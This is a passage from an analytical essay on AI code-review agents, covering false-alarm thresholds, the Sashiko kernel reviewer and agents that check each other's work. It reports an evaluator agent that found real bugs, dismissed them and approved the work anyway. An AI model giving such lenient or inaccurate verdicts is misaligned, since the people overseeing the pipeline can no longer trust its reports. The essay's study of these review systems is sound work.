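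They weigh the benefit of a correct comment, s, against the cost of checking any comment, v, and the extra harm from a false one, f. Rearranging their formula, a comment is worth posting if the probability that it is right exceeds

(v + f)/(s + f)

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing another 20 minutes. A comment that could save five hours is worth posting if it has more than a 9% chance of being right, while one that could save 20 minutes needs more than a 75% chance. A system that used a single confidence threshold for all comments would therefore suppress too many warnings about serious bugs or post too many about trivial ones.

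When automated checks are used to train code-writing models, Trębacz and colleagues tune them to catch as many mistakes as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. The deployed reviewer's threshold was instead chosen to save people's attention, and an orchestrator that uses this reviewer as its acceptance test would be using that threshold too. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

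*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes another OpenAI team, whose agents wrote all the code for an internal product and review each other's changes. The authoring agent responds to comments and revises until every agent reviewer is satisfied, and human review is optional. If three reviewers each independently rejected 15% of correct changes, 39% of correct changes would draw at least one false objection per round, so the rule depends on the authoring agent handling those objections well.

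The same team has few other requirements that can block a change, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". In the terms used here, L is small compared with the loss from delay. Lopopolo says having so few requirements would be irresponsible where agents produce less code. Corrections also used to take more of the team's time. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor agent-written code before they gave much of that work to agents.

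*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes Anthropic's reviewer, a group of agents that look for bugs, check each other's findings and rank them by severity. Only a person can approve a change. After Anthropic adopted the reviewer, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

The product's documentation also suggests raising the severity threshold after the first review. A team can tell the reviewer to report only important problems from then on, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach a seventh round over style.

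### Sashiko and the Linux kernel

Sashiko is an AI system that reviews patches sent to the Linux kernel's mailing lists. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of a set of bugs identified from 1,000 recent fixes. Human reviewers had missed every bug in the set, so Sashiko's false-acceptance rate (fa) of about 46% applies to bugs that are unusually hard to catch. The test doesn't measure false alarms.

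Roman Gushchin, who announced the review system Sashiko in March 2026, discussed the balance between false alarms and missed bugs with the kernel maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*. Gushchin believed that the early prompts avoided false alarms but missed real bugs as a result. He considered sending out only reviews that reported critical or high-severity problems. Stoakes estimated that about half the comments on one of his sets of patches were noise, but said the comments had still led to fixes for a number of bugs. Gushchin wanted a collection of perfect commits for measuring false alarms, but both men doubted that perfect commits existed.

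LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that the maintainer Andrew Morton then proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments, and that Stoakes objected. According to *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), Morton cited a hit rate of about 60%, and Stoakes replied that this counted reviews rather than individual comments. The analysis found 466 comments in 204 reviews, about 2.3 per review. If 60% of reviews contain at least one real bug and each comment is equally likely to be right, about a third of the comments are right.

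In 19% of the reviews analysed, Sashiko raised real bugs that were there before the patch. An orchestrator that sent a patch back for such a bug would reject correct work.

The most serious concern was that convincing false comments might lead developers to introduce bugs, perhaps more than the true comments remove. A commenter called iabervon raised it on the news site LWN, in an exchange with Paf (2026) in *False positive identification rate*. Paf thought it was overblown, having never seen Sashiko firmly assert a bug that wasn't there. Another developer, calvinowens (2026), wrote in *Neat* that some of Sashiko's proposed solutions were confusing, but that rejecting false alarms was instructive. None of the three reported a bug caused by a false comment.

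As a rough calculation, suppose a third of comments are right. If developers fix every real bug, false comments cancel the benefit only if half of them lead to a new bug of similar severity. If developers fix only half of the real bugs, a quarter of the false comments leading to such bugs is enough. Experienced kernel developers probably do better than that, but some of the AI authors tested with false accusations did worse.

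### When a review is worth its cost

An engineer at Anthropic described building whole applications with one agent that writes the code and another that tests the running program. The work fails if it scores below a fixed threshold on any criterion, such as functionality or visual design. If the tester wrongly failed 5% of good work on each of four criteria, and these errors were independent, about 19% of good work would go back for revision. Reviewing everything also wastes effort when the agent doing the work is already reliable.

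At first, the evaluator was too lenient. It would find a real bug, dismiss it as unimportant and approve the work. Several times, the engineer read its logs, looked for judgements he or she disagreed with and changed the prompt. The engineer also sometimes preferred a middle version of a design to the last one, which is another reason to keep earlier versions.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught important problems throughout the build. After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer had the evaluator check only the finished application, and concluded that it was worth its cost only on tasks the coding agent could not do reliably alone. This agrees with the theory, though the evidence is one engineer's experience with a few builds.

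To skip reviews safely, an orchestrator needs to know in advance which ones will find nothing. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had Claude and OpenAI's Codex review each other's answers to 20 questions about a codebase. Another Claude model judged that eight of the 20 reviews (40%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 64%) contained an important finding. At that rate, a review is worthwhile on average if an important finding is worth more than 2.5 times the cost of a review. Across the interval, this threshold ranges from 1.6 to 5.2 times the cost.

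Nobody knew beforehand that the other 12 reviews would find nothing important, so they could not necessarily have been skipped. Xu and Chen are now testing small models that use details such as task type and answer length to predict whether a review will find anything important. Every review still takes place, so Xu and Chen can check what a skipped one would have found. They have not reported a result.

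They had to restart that study after a test showed that their software would count a review as complete if it crashed after giving a well-formed verdict. They had not recorded which reviews crashed, so they could not tell whether this fault had affected their data. Because of an earlier fault, the software had accepted a clean verdict even when the reviewer received only 1% of the text. The software now records such cases as failed reviews, whereas Honegumi would approve the code.

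### What deployment records leave out

Code authors edit their code after 52.7% of the comments made by Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer. The share of comments that are correct could be much higher or lower, because authors may ignore a correct comment that seems too minor, or act on a false one to get the change approved. If authors act on 60% of correct comments and 5% of false ones, about 87% of the comments are correct. If they act on 90% of correct comments and 40% of false ones, only about 25% are.

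OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) defines its reviewer's precision as the share of suggestions that code authors incorporate. A false suggestion therefore raises the measured precision if it persuades an author to spoil correct code. Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect, but they may not mark every finding they disagree with.

Missed defects are even harder to count, because people rarely check accepted work again. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer merged changes now need later bug fixes, but give no figures. Sashiko's test on past fixes is one way to study accepted work, but like the other records, it leaves out defects that the reviewer, the maintainers and the users have all missed.
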